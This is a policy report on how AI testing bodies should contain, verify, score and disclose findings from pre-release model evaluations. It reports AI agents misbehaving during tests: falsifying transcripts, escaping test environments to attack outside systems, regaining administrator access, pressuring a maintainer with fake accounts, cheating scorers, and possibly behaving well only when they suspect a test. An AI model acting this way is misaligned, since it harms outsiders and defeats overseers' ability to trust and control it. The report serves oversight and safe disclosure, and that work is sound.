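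Testers should copy the prompts, settings, model version, transcripts and network records to storage that the agents can't reach. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that investigators should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted and protect logging systems as critical security infrastructure. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI meant only that the agents hadn't altered the stored logs. An unaltered log can still contain a false output, so testers should compare the logs with network records from a separate system.

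Next, the testing body should restrict the transcripts and outputs to a short list of named people, because after an incident like this one they may contain working attacks and other people's passwords. It can still tell others that something happened. In May one OpenAI team knew about the agents' messages, but in July the leaders handling the incident did not understand why the messages mattered. A one-paragraph notice with no technical detail could have reached those leaders without spreading anything dangerous.

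The fourth step is to check whether anything left the test environment, including model weights, credentials, jailbreaks and messages to outsiders. The search has to cover other tests and the period before the first alert. After four incidents in which its models reached outside systems, Anthropic scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other cases as severe. All four incidents occurred in evaluations built by one partner, which had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access but had mistakenly connected it to the internet. OpenAI also searched and found that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident.

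Anything the agents leave behind can also cause a second incident. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. Testers should therefore save a copy of the environment as evidence, then clean or rebuild it before restarting.

Someone should tell the named contacts at the developer and the testing body within the first hour, while this work is still going on. The first message only needs to cover what happened, which model version was involved, what has stopped and what is still unknown. If an outsider may have lost credentials, someone should warn them immediately. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face before it was sure the two incidents were connected, and Hugging Face's reply helped establish that they were.

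AISI had to take these steps itself in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes agents in a routine cyber evaluation taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safeguards. Cyber Daily reported 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

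AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. The legal news service Out-Law reports that AISI declared an incident, ended the tests and quarantined the environments. AISI responded well in that first hour, but the activity had begun on July 25, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). The attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm, but it was partly luck that three unnoticed days did not lead to something worse.

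AISI also handled the restart better than OpenAI had in early July. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of runs, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. On October 1, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI had made the changes and could resume most of its testing.

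### Who may pause without asking

The engineer on duty should be able to pause a run at any hour without asking a manager or the other organisation. A pause is easy to reverse, while an agent attacking an outside system can do a lot of damage while people discuss whether to stop it. Rein cites another OpenAI case, in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

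On June 27, the on-call staff looked at the evidence and advised against stopping, so having the authority to stop would not have been enough. A default, such as the 30-minute rule OpenAI adopted afterwards, helps more in that situation. OpenAI is also working on a system that automatically ends an evaluation if nobody answers the alert.

Either the developer or the government testers should be able to pause the runs, but both should have to agree before the runs resume. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. A developer could pause a test because it is going badly for the company, so the testing agreement should extend the testers' access by the length of any pause the developer orders. It should also let them continue any work that can't affect outsiders during the pause.

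### Repeating the result

Once the test is secure, the testers need to check whether the result is real. For a capability or safeguard finding, they should repeat the task with the same model version, prompt, tools and time limit, and count only the new attempts, because alarming early results tend to be exaggerated. If the model succeeds in four of its first ten attempts and then in three of twenty new ones, the better estimate of its success rate is 15% (95% confidence interval about 3% to 38%), rather than the 23% from pooling all thirty.

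A second team should then try to reproduce the result from written instructions on its own machines. If it can't, the first team may have unknowingly given the model a hint or failed to record an important setting. The teams should find out why their results differ before they dismiss the finding. AISI and CAISI could reproduce each other's results if their agreements with the developer allow it, but on the first day, two colleagues who had no part in the original test are enough. After a control finding, the second team should work only in simulation.

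The testers also have to rule out leaked answers. A model may have seen the task in training or found the solution during the test. In ExploitGym, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the expected answer to any task, and METR understood that OpenAI's scorer did not check how they got it. Anyone who read only the scores could have mistaken cheating for skill at the assigned task. AISI recently reported that every frontier model it tested for cheating cheated, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. Whoever confirms a success from the logs should also look for cheating, and the testers should try the model on new tasks of similar difficulty. If its score drops sharply, the original answers had probably leaked.

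Testers can easily catch cheating by adding a few tasks that nobody can solve honestly, because any apparent success on them must be false. However, such tasks can provoke the behaviour testers are trying to avoid. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Testers should use impossible tasks only in an environment with no route out, and should give the agent a way to report that a task is broken.

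Scoring errors are the other common cause of false findings. Two people should grade the important transcripts without knowing each other's verdicts. When there are too many transcripts to read, testers have to use AI graders. METR did this, though it described its analysis agents as "often-unreliable". It mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. A LessWrong commenter pointed to a footnote in which METR described one analysis agent failing to make clear that another agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Using a grader from a different developer would be a sensible precaution.

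Hugging Face first tried commercial models for its investigation, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the attack data. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A testing body should choose and vet a model for this work before it needs one.

### Comparing with older and free models

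A confirmed capability may add little danger if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. To estimate the uplift, testers should run the same tasks on the developer's previous model and on the best models anyone can download. The downloadable models matter most, because they remain available even if the new model is held back. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* made this kind of comparison and found a marked improvement over earlier models on simulated multi-step attacks.

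Suppose on the ninth day of a three-week evaluation, a tester finds a jailbreak that gets the new model to write working attacks on industrial software. With the jailbreak, the model completes 11 of 20 tasks. The developer's previous model completes four, and the best downloadable model completes three. If the new model and its predecessor were equally capable, a gap at least this large between them would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

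Comparing the new model with older ones can exaggerate or understate the gap between them. Testers will exaggerate it if they spend a week tuning prompts for the new model and ten minutes on an older one, so each model should get the same tools, attempts and effort. They will understate it if they show the older models where the flaw is, when finding it was the hard part, so every model should also start with the same information.

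### Why a low score is weaker evidence

Once testers have ruled out cheating and scoring errors, a high score on a capability test is strong evidence that the model has the capability, because it can't perform a task without the skill to do it. A low score may mean the model lacks the skill, but it could also come from a refusal, a faulty setup, or a model that recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

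Recognition is a particular problem for alignment evaluations, which test how a model chooses to behave. UK AISI has described them as much harder than capability tests, because they have to establish whether a model will misbehave given the chance, not just whether it could.

A model that recognizes tests could be much more likely to pass them. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in ten scenarios that it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected none of 100 scenarios, its chance of a clean record would be about 0.003% (0.9¹⁰⁰). If it suspected 95 of them, the chance would be 59% (0.9⁵), and testers could not tell from the clean record alone that it had suspected any.

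A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave exactly as it would otherwise, so suspicion alone doesn't show that it is hiding anything. But good behaviour is much weaker evidence from a model that often suspects a test than from one that doesn't. Testers can compare how the model behaved in scenarios where it raised the possibility of a test with how it behaved in those where it didn't, though they will have few of the latter if it nearly always raises it. They can also make the tests look more like ordinary work.

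Reading the model's reasoning may become less helpful too. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind that post, adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. After an alarming result, testers should therefore find out what caused it before clearing the model, even if a few reruns are clean.

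### Scoring the severity

Testers and developers also need a common way to describe how bad a confirmed finding is. In June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed four criteria for jailbreaks, which the company was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The table applies them to the industrial software jailbreak. Anthropic's proposal has no numbers, so the scale from 0 to 3 is only an illustration.

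| Criterion | Low if | High if | The hypothetical jailbreak | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models do as well | It greatly speeds up even experts | 11 of 20 tasks, against 4 and 3 for the other models | 3 |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | One technique works for many targets or methods | Works for five of eight kinds of attack | 2 |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Takes about ten tries, and an expert has to finish the code | 1 |
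| Discoverability | It takes specialist knowledge to find | It is already widely known online | Took a specialist three days, with tools the public lacks | 0 |

Adding the scores gives a moderate 6 out of 12, while multiplying them gives zero. The proposal has no rule for combining the criteria, and a single score would probably hide too much. Reading them in pairs, as Anthropic's description suggests, is more useful. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker would get, and here they are high enough that the developer should fix the flaw before launch. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability indicate how soon an attack could follow. Both are low here, so the testers can take a day or two to check the result. If the same prompt then appeared on a public forum, discoverability would rise from 0 to 3 and the testers would have only hours to finish checking.

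The criteria are a good start, particularly because they separate what a jailbreak provides from how quickly someone could use it. Their main weakness is that none of them directly measures how much harm would result. A jailbreak that helped with only one kind of attack would score low for breadth even if that attack could shut down a power grid. The criteria also don't fit a control finding, or a capability finding made with the safeguards already off. And a developer that scores its own model has an interest in a low result. Anthropic published the criteria in the same post where it argued that the jailbreak behind Fable 5's suspension was minor. The testing body should do its own scoring and record any disagreement.

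Anthropic promised to begin preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks once it had confirmed their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. By that standard, a finding from an unreleased model would rarely be urgent. For testing before release, the most severe class should include jailbreaks that could cause such damage after launch.

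### Acting before the checks are complete

Reproducing a result properly may take several days, and some decisions can't wait that long. Whether to act on an unconfirmed finding depends on how likely it is to be real, how much harm waiting would allow, and how much harm a false alarm would do. If leaving a real incident running for a day would do fifty times as much damage as losing a day of testing, the testers should pause whenever the probability that the incident is real is above 2%.

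The events of 2026 suggest that pausing a test causes much less delay than an incident can. Fifty false alarms that each stopped a test for half an hour would take up 25 hours. AISI's incident interrupted its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Earlier pauses might not have prevented all of that disruption, but they could have been worthwhile even if many were false alarms.

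Staff who have seen forty false alarms may not take the next one seriously. Testing bodies should record every pause and its outcome so that they can adjust a monitor that raises too many false alarms. METR has urged developers to log their incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

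Delaying a launch by a day disrupts the developer much more than pausing a test, so it needs stronger evidence. Midway through a three-week evaluation, a delay may not be necessary, since the testers can finish checking the result before the launch date. If the finding comes the day before launch, the decision depends mostly on the type of release. A developer that is about to publish a model's weights should wait the extra day even if the finding is probably false, because it can't take the weights back. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could start with a small group of users instead.

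Before the checks are complete, the testers should save the evidence, limit access to it and send the developer a warning marked "unconfirmed". The developer should keep an unchanged copy of the tested version, avoid giving more of its staff access to the model, and switch on a stricter filter if the problem is a jailbreak. A public statement or a request to cancel the launch can usually wait until a second team has reproduced the result.

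## Telling the developer and setting a deadline

After testers warn the developer, it might fix the problem that afternoon or leave it until after the launch. People who report security flaws to software companies have faced this uncertainty for decades and handle it through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company that can fix the flaw, keeps the details private for a fixed time, and then publishes them. Government testers already tell the developer privately, but no public agreement sets a deadline for the developer to respond.

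### From report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a way to take over a widely used email server. She sends the vendor, the company that makes the software, a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The vendor confirms the flaw, then writes and releases a patch. One or both of them publish an advisory so customers know to install the patch.

If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several vendors, she can ask for help from a coordinator such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case, contact the vendor and start planning publication.

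The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports of flaws from outsiders and publishes advisories. A second standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how the vendor investigates and repairs the flaws internally. Neither specifies a number of days before publication, so finders and coordinators set the deadlines.

Deadlines arose because a vendor can save money by leaving a flaw unfixed, while its customers carry a risk they don't know about. Frustrated researchers often published flaws to force the vendor to act. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after they were reported to it, whether or not a patch existed. This gave vendors some time to fix flaws and researchers a reason to wait.

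Some evidence suggests that deadlines work. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reported that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates (Project Zero, 2019). The team chose these two examples while defending its own policy, and the vendors might have improved anyway. But vendors had good reason to take the deadline seriously, since Google had extended it in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One exception was for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which took 216 days.

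### The current deadlines

The table shows the rules in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Project Zero's new policy, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. Silvanovich (2026) announced Project Zero's policy on November 13 in *Policy and Disclosure*.

| Rule | Usual limit | If attackers are already using the flaw |
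|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, then publication with or without a patch | Probably sooner, case by case |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | 7 days, under Google's general policy |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 7 days |
| Cyber Resilience Act, since September 11, 2026 | None | Early warning to the authorities within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix |

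Until November, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave vendors 90 days to release a patch and their users another 30 days to install it. If a vendor released a patch on day 47, the team published the flaw's details on day 77. Silvanovich explains that AI models have made attackers more likely to find the same flaw within the 90 days. Once a patch is out, attackers can also use a model to work out almost immediately what it fixes, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy.

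Project Zero asked vendors about shorter deadlines before adopting them. The vendors worried most that the team would publish flaws before vendors had finished improving their repair processes. They also feared that a tight deadline would lead them to handle Project Zero's reports before more severe ones, and that some vendors would give up on a deadline they couldn't meet. The team responded by shortening the deadlines in stages.

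Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch before sharing full technical details, and it gives vendors longer to fix less severe flaws. Project Zero ignores severity when setting deadlines because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. That makes sense for a team that reports only serious flaws, but government testers report everything from a narrow jailbreak to a model that can take over a network, so they should set their deadlines by severity.

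A deadline also works only if someone can make the repair. Aspen Digital reported that vendors had patched only 75 of the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported by May 22, 2026, and that several maintainers of open-source projects had asked the company to slow down. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published some high- and critical-severity flaws past its own 90-day limit, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. A large AI developer repairing its own model has much less excuse for delay than a volunteer maintaining free software.

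The European rule requires a manufacturer to tell the authorities about a flaw, whereas the other rules set a date for telling the public. It covers severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The first notice can be very short, and the manufacturer adds the nature of the flaw and the protective measures by the 72-hour deadline. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notice. A jailbreak that government testers find before launch would not normally count as an actively exploited flaw.

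Two features of the Act would suit AI testing. It lets companies report in stages, so they can send a warning before they understand the problem. It also protects voluntary reporters, who can submit near-misses without taking on additional obligations. American developers have no comparable public assurance, though the export controls of June 2026 gave them good reason to want one.

The deadline's starting point also matters. CERT/CC's policy counts 45 days from the initial report, but its process guide counts from the first attempt to contact the vendor. A one-day difference hardly matters over 45 days, but it would use up an entire 24-hour deadline.

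### When a government keeps a flaw secret

Governments sometimes find flaws that they would rather exploit than report. In the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a board from several agencies, working under the National Security Council, decides which flaws the NSA and other agencies disclose to companies and which they keep for intelligence or law enforcement. "Equities" means the competing interests at stake. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation (2017), the NSA serves as the secretariat, preparing agendas and keeping records.

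White House official Rob Joyce said in 2017 that the NSA had historically disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it found. That figure gives little indication of how dangerous the others were. After a group called the Shadow Brokers published 300 megabytes of the agency's attack code, Schneier (2016) argued in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the NSA was leaving everyone's networks unsafe. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which used a stolen NSA tool, disrupted hospitals across Britain.

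The British process starts from the presumption that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ may keep a flaw secret only if doing so has a clear and overriding national security benefit. A technical panel considers the case first, then a board that includes other departments. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm, makes the final decision, SecurityWeek reported. If a flaw is kept secret, officials must review that decision within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the intelligence agencies, has had a statutory duty to oversee the process since December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*.

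In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord complained that the people making these decisions in Britain came almost exclusively from the intelligence community. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defended the arrangement in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. If the NCSC were separate, he argued, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened to them.

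### Does AI testing create the same conflict?

The NSA's director decides which models the American framework covers, and AISI works closely with the NCSC. So intelligence agencies, or their defensive arms, are already involved in testing. eWeek's *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation* describes reports that the NSA also uses Mythos to scan its own systems for flaws. That use is defensive, but the same model could find flaws in other countries' networks too.

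An intelligence agency that tests models could have a conflict of interest in at least three ways. If it found flaws like the ones CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent, it would have a reason to keep them secret, since its targets may use the same product. A model under test may also find new flaws in other companies' software, which the agency could want to exploit. And an agency with early access to a powerful model might not mind if everyone else had to wait for it.

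There are also good reasons to involve the agencies. Their staff know how real attackers operate, which civilian testers would struggle to learn from public sources. They can't keep a capability secret from the developer for long, because the developer has the model and runs its own tests. They also have little need to keep ordinary jailbreaks secret, since developers often give government testers a version with the safeguards reduced. Levy's argument also applies here, because an agency excluded from testing would still study the models after release, with fewer civilians watching.

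The conflict therefore seems minor for capability findings but serious for flaws that let an outsider hijack an AI product. Keeping the agencies out would lose too much expertise. Instead, the testing agreement should require testers to report every flaw in the developer's model or product within a day, without first putting it through an equities process. Flaws in other companies' software should go to those companies unless the board decides otherwise. Because the American framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether its limits on use allow the NSA to exploit what it learns from a test.

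### How well the software rules fit AI

Jailbreaks fit the software model fairly well. After Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automatic filter that blocks harmful requests. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, a fix like this reaches every user at once, but many customers take weeks to install a software patch.

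The fix may be less complete than a good software patch, though, because a new classifier blocks a technique and perhaps some similar ones without removing the underlying flaw. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Its new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. A retest should therefore try variations of the original prompt and measure how often the fix blocks ordinary users' harmless requests.

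Publishing the details is harder to justify for a hosted model than for software. Software customers need an advisory to know they should install a patch, but users of a hosted model don't have to do anything. The same jailbreak may still work on another company's model, so publishing it after 30 days could help attackers more than users. Yet if nothing becomes public, the deadline puts little pressure on the developer.

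In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial of publishing a short notice about a week after reporting each flaw (Willis, 2025). The notice would give the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. A testing body could do the same for a finding that a developer has failed to address. Even the name of an unreleased model may be confidential, so the agreement would have to allow the notice in advance.

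A deadline suits capability findings much less well, because there is usually nothing to patch. A developer can train a model to refuse or put a filter in front of it, but the underlying ability generally remains. Others have to do much of the repair, such as a power company fixing the systems that the model could attack. Defenders then have until the deadline to prepare.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes this kind of preparation for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run websites. It reports that OpenAI led a two-month effort in which PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while partners such as Cloudflare helped prepare protections before the flaws became public. The security company Calif had found one of the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol. Another company, Wiz, independently discovered and reported both.

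Another difficulty, which Wiz's discovery illustrates, is that other people may soon reach the same result. Anthropic has seen others independently find more of the flaws it reports as models improve. Aspen Digital describes how the researcher Niels Provos replicated findings from Mythos using commercially available models and software to coordinate them. If there is a 20% chance each month that another developer's model reaches a given capability, the chance is 49% within three months and 74% within six. Defenders should plan on having weeks or a few months.

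Replications can make a new model's lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic found that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit in the Amazon report, but reproducing a known exploit is easier than finding it.

A deadline that falls after a model's weights are published is almost useless because nobody can recall the copies, so the developer has to answer before publication. Even Anthropic's 30-day deadline would have expired too late for Kimi K3, whose weights were due eleven days after its launch.

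Government testers also have less leverage than independent researchers. Project Zero can look for flaws in a vendor's software without permission and publish whatever it finds. A testing body that did the same could lose access to the developer's next model. Applying the same rule to every developer would help, because no company could treat a deadline as a hostile act aimed at it. Google's policy is likewise to treat all vendors strictly equally.

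### Proposals for AI, and what has come of them

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) sets out the best-known scheme for reporting capabilities. "Dual-use" means useful for both protection and attack. Anyone who finds evidence of such a capability, including the developer, would report it to a central coordinator. The coordinator would assess the report and pass important ones to defenders, meaning the agencies and companies able to analyse and respond to the threat. Some reports would be voluntary, and the law could require others.

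The scheme's main strength is that it treats a capability as a problem for the people it could harm as well as for the developer. A developer whose model turns out to be good at attacking water systems can't fix those systems. A coordinator that hears from several developers could also notice that three of them had reached the same capability within a month, which the developers themselves might not know.

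One objection is that the coordinator would hold a collection of the most dangerous findings in the country, which foreign spies would want to steal. This problem seems manageable if the coordinator keeps summaries and leaves prompts and transcripts with the testers. Another objection is that developers may look less hard for capabilities they would have to report, which is a good reason to have government testers look as well. A third is that defenders may be unable to act on a vague warning that a model is better at hacking.

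The United States has adopted part of the idea. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to share the results of their safety tests with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, working with industry, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse resembles O'Brien's coordinator, but its job is to validate software flaws and coordinate patches. The order does not require it to handle reports that a model has gained a dangerous capability.

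*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) focuses on flaws in AI systems that are already available to the public. It proposes that researchers use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct, that developers run broad programmes for receiving reports and promise not to sue good-faith researchers, and that new shared infrastructure send each report to every company it affects. A shared channel is particularly useful for jailbreaks, which may work on several companies' models.

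Developers might receive too many poor reports, and even good reports can overwhelm the people receiving them, as they did the open-source maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down. A standard form should help by letting staff reject reports they can't reproduce. Companies might also worry that attackers would claim to be researchers when caught, so any legal protection needs clear conditions, such as requiring researchers to stop once they confirm the flaw and to keep the details private for a set time.

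Companies have begun to adopt some of this. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, let officials test the new safeguards, and create a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. The programme covers one model and one kind of harm, much less than Longpre and colleagues wanted.

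OpenAI has concentrated on flaws that models find in other people's software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the company's five-stage plan, which is based on the PHP work and lets a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. This rule is sensible for software but would be a poor one for a dangerous capability, because the developer would then decide whether the people at risk heard about it.

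Legal protection for researchers has made less progress. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten state bills on frontier AI and found that none protected researchers who use AI models to look for security flaws. In May, the same group's *Policy Pulse* (2026) still raised the questions of who should assess universal jailbreaks and what deadline makes sense when a flaw affects "every API consumer", meaning everyone whose software connects to the model.

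### A timetable for a safeguard failure

In the earlier example, a tester finds the industrial software jailbreak on the ninth day of a three-week evaluation. Suppose the launch is then twelve days away. The times below count from when the tester finds the jailbreak, so nobody can delay them by arguing about whether the result is real.

| When | What the testers send | What the developer sends back |
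|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | A warning marked "unconfirmed", with the model version, the kind of harm and what is still unknown | An acknowledgement from a named person, and confirmation that it has saved an unchanged copy of the model |
| Day 1 | The jailbreak and transcripts through a secure channel, with the results of the first repeat | Whether it can reproduce the result, which of its other models are affected, and what temporary filter it has switched on |
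| Day 7 | The second team's results, the severity scores and any variations that get past the temporary filter | A fixed version for retesting, and how often the fix blocks harmless requests |
| Day 30 | Retest results for the version the public is using, and a list of the material the testers are keeping | A closing report on the cause, the fix and any sign that users had found the same jailbreak |

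The reply on day 7 is the most important, because it leaves five days to retest the fix before launch. Software deadlines of 30 or 45 days would end well after the launch. But a week may be too short to produce a fix. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 was ready 18 days after the government's order, and a fix that took as long here would arrive six days after the planned launch. The developer should still reply on day 7 with a date for the fix and a temporary measure, such as switching off the affected feature. Google similarly says that its seven-day limit may be too short for a patch but is long enough to publish advice on reducing the danger.

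On day 1 the developer also has to check its other models, since the same jailbreak may already work on one that the public is using, which would be the more urgent problem. If there are signs that attackers have found the jailbreak, the developer should reply within 72 hours instead of by day 7. The Cyber Resilience Act allows the same 72 hours for a full notice about an exploited flaw.

### A timetable for an unexpected capability

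Suppose that on the same ninth day, with its safeguards off, the model takes over a simulated network that has no planted vulnerability. Nobody expected this, and there is no flaw for the developer to repair.

| When | What the testers send | What the developer sends back |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | A warning marked "unconfirmed", with the task, the number of attempts and the fact that the safeguards were off | An acknowledgement, and a list of the teams already using the model inside the company |
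| Day 1 | The logs, a second evaluator's confirmation and the first checks for leaked answers | Its own results on similar tasks, and any new limits on internal use |
| Day 7 | Results from new attempts, from tests with the safeguards on, and from older and downloadable models | A release plan that names who will get access, behind which safeguards, and how the company is protecting the weights |
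| Day 30 | An estimate of how soon other models will match the capability, and test results for the released version if there is one | A report on attempted misuse and on how the safeguards performed, or the reasons for any continuing delay |

The developer's reply in the first hour has to cover internal use of the model, because staff may have been running it for weeks. Their access to an unrestricted version could matter more than the public launch, particularly if someone might steal the weights.

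By day 7, the testers should be able to tell the developer whether the public could access the capability and how far behind the downloadable models are. Those two findings determine how much the release plan has to change. A developer that intends to publish the weights should wait until it has sent the day 7 reply and the testers have had time to read it.

On day 30, the testers estimate when other models will match this one, and that estimate sets the next deadline. If they expect it to take about three months, defenders need to finish their most urgent work within that time, and the testers should check the estimate each month. Holding the model back for longer would achieve less and less as others caught up.

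### If the developer doesn't answer

From January, Anthropic will aim to contact an outside coordinator if a software maintainer hasn't responded after 15 days. A testing body with 12 days until launch can't wait that long. If nobody acknowledges the warning within an hour, the testers should call the developer's second contact. If they still have no answer after 24 hours, the head of the testing body should call the developer's chief executive.

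A developer may also reply on time and reject the finding. CERT/CC handles this well by publishing the vendor's statement alongside its own assessment, even when they disagree. The testers should attach the developer's full objections to their report, so that anyone who has to act on it can read both. If the developer misses the day 7 or day 30 deadline, the agreement should allow a short public notice, without technical details, that a finding remains unresolved.

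If the developer's engineers lack clearance for some of the evidence, the testers should prepare an unclassified version by day 1. An engineer repairing a filter needs the prompt and the model's answer, but usually doesn't need the intelligence that led the testers to try that prompt.

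## Deciding who else may know

By the end of the first day, the testers and the developer both have the details of a serious finding, while the people it endangers usually know nothing about it. A power company can't prepare for an attack it hasn't heard of, but each extra person who learns how to carry out the attack could leak the method. Testers should tell anyone who can usefully act on the finding, and give them only the details they need, which for most recipients are a small part of the file.

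### Other agencies

After a cyber finding, CISA is usually the most useful agency to tell, because it can warn the companies that run power grids and water systems. After a chemical or biological finding, government scientists can judge whether the model's instructions would work. If the model has found flaws in other companies' software, the testers can use the clearinghouse that the White House launched with industry in July 2026, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

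The main risk for the developer is that another agency will use the information to act against it. On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the commerce secretary ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to that model and to Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, links the order to a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. A testing agreement can list the agencies that receive findings automatically and require the testing body to tell the developer when it adds another, but it can't and shouldn't promise that the government will never act on a finding.

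### Allied testing bodies

An allied testing body can reproduce the result and warn its own country's infrastructure companies. But telling that body risks leaks and could give a foreign government a powerful hacking tool before American companies have fixed their systems.

The second worry led to a public dispute in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first and this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and said the model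 was available only to a set of American organisations.

The administration reversed the request within weeks, the Telegraph reported on October 11. According to Reuters' account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), neither company nor the president's representatives immediately responded to questions. The written rules may still be unclear. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published two days after the Telegraph's report, lists as unresolved whether the unpublished American framework bars sharing models with foreign governments.

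The administration was right that a model that finds flaws in common software gives an advantage to whoever has it first. But a strict American-first order could leave AISI with no time to test the model before launch. If American agencies used their full 30 days and the launch followed immediately, AISI would start testing a model that the public already had. British hospitals, which run much of the same software as American ones, would also lose a month of preparation.

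It would be better for both bodies to test at the same time and delay only particular findings. If CAISI found a serious flaw in an American power company's systems, for example, it could withhold the technical details from AISI for a few days while the company fixed the flaw. AISI could do the same for a British company, and neither body would have to stop testing.

### Rival developers

A rival can use a warning to check whether the same jailbreak works on its own models, or whether its test environments have the same fault. However, the events of 2026 suggest that a general warning isn't enough. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. Four days later, AISI's agents began taking unsanctioned action against outsiders, and in August an Anthropic model under test submitted 19 visa applications to the State Department. Both organisations could have read about OpenAI's incident,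 but a list of specific checks, such as confirming that a supposedly isolated machine can't reach the internet, might have helped more.

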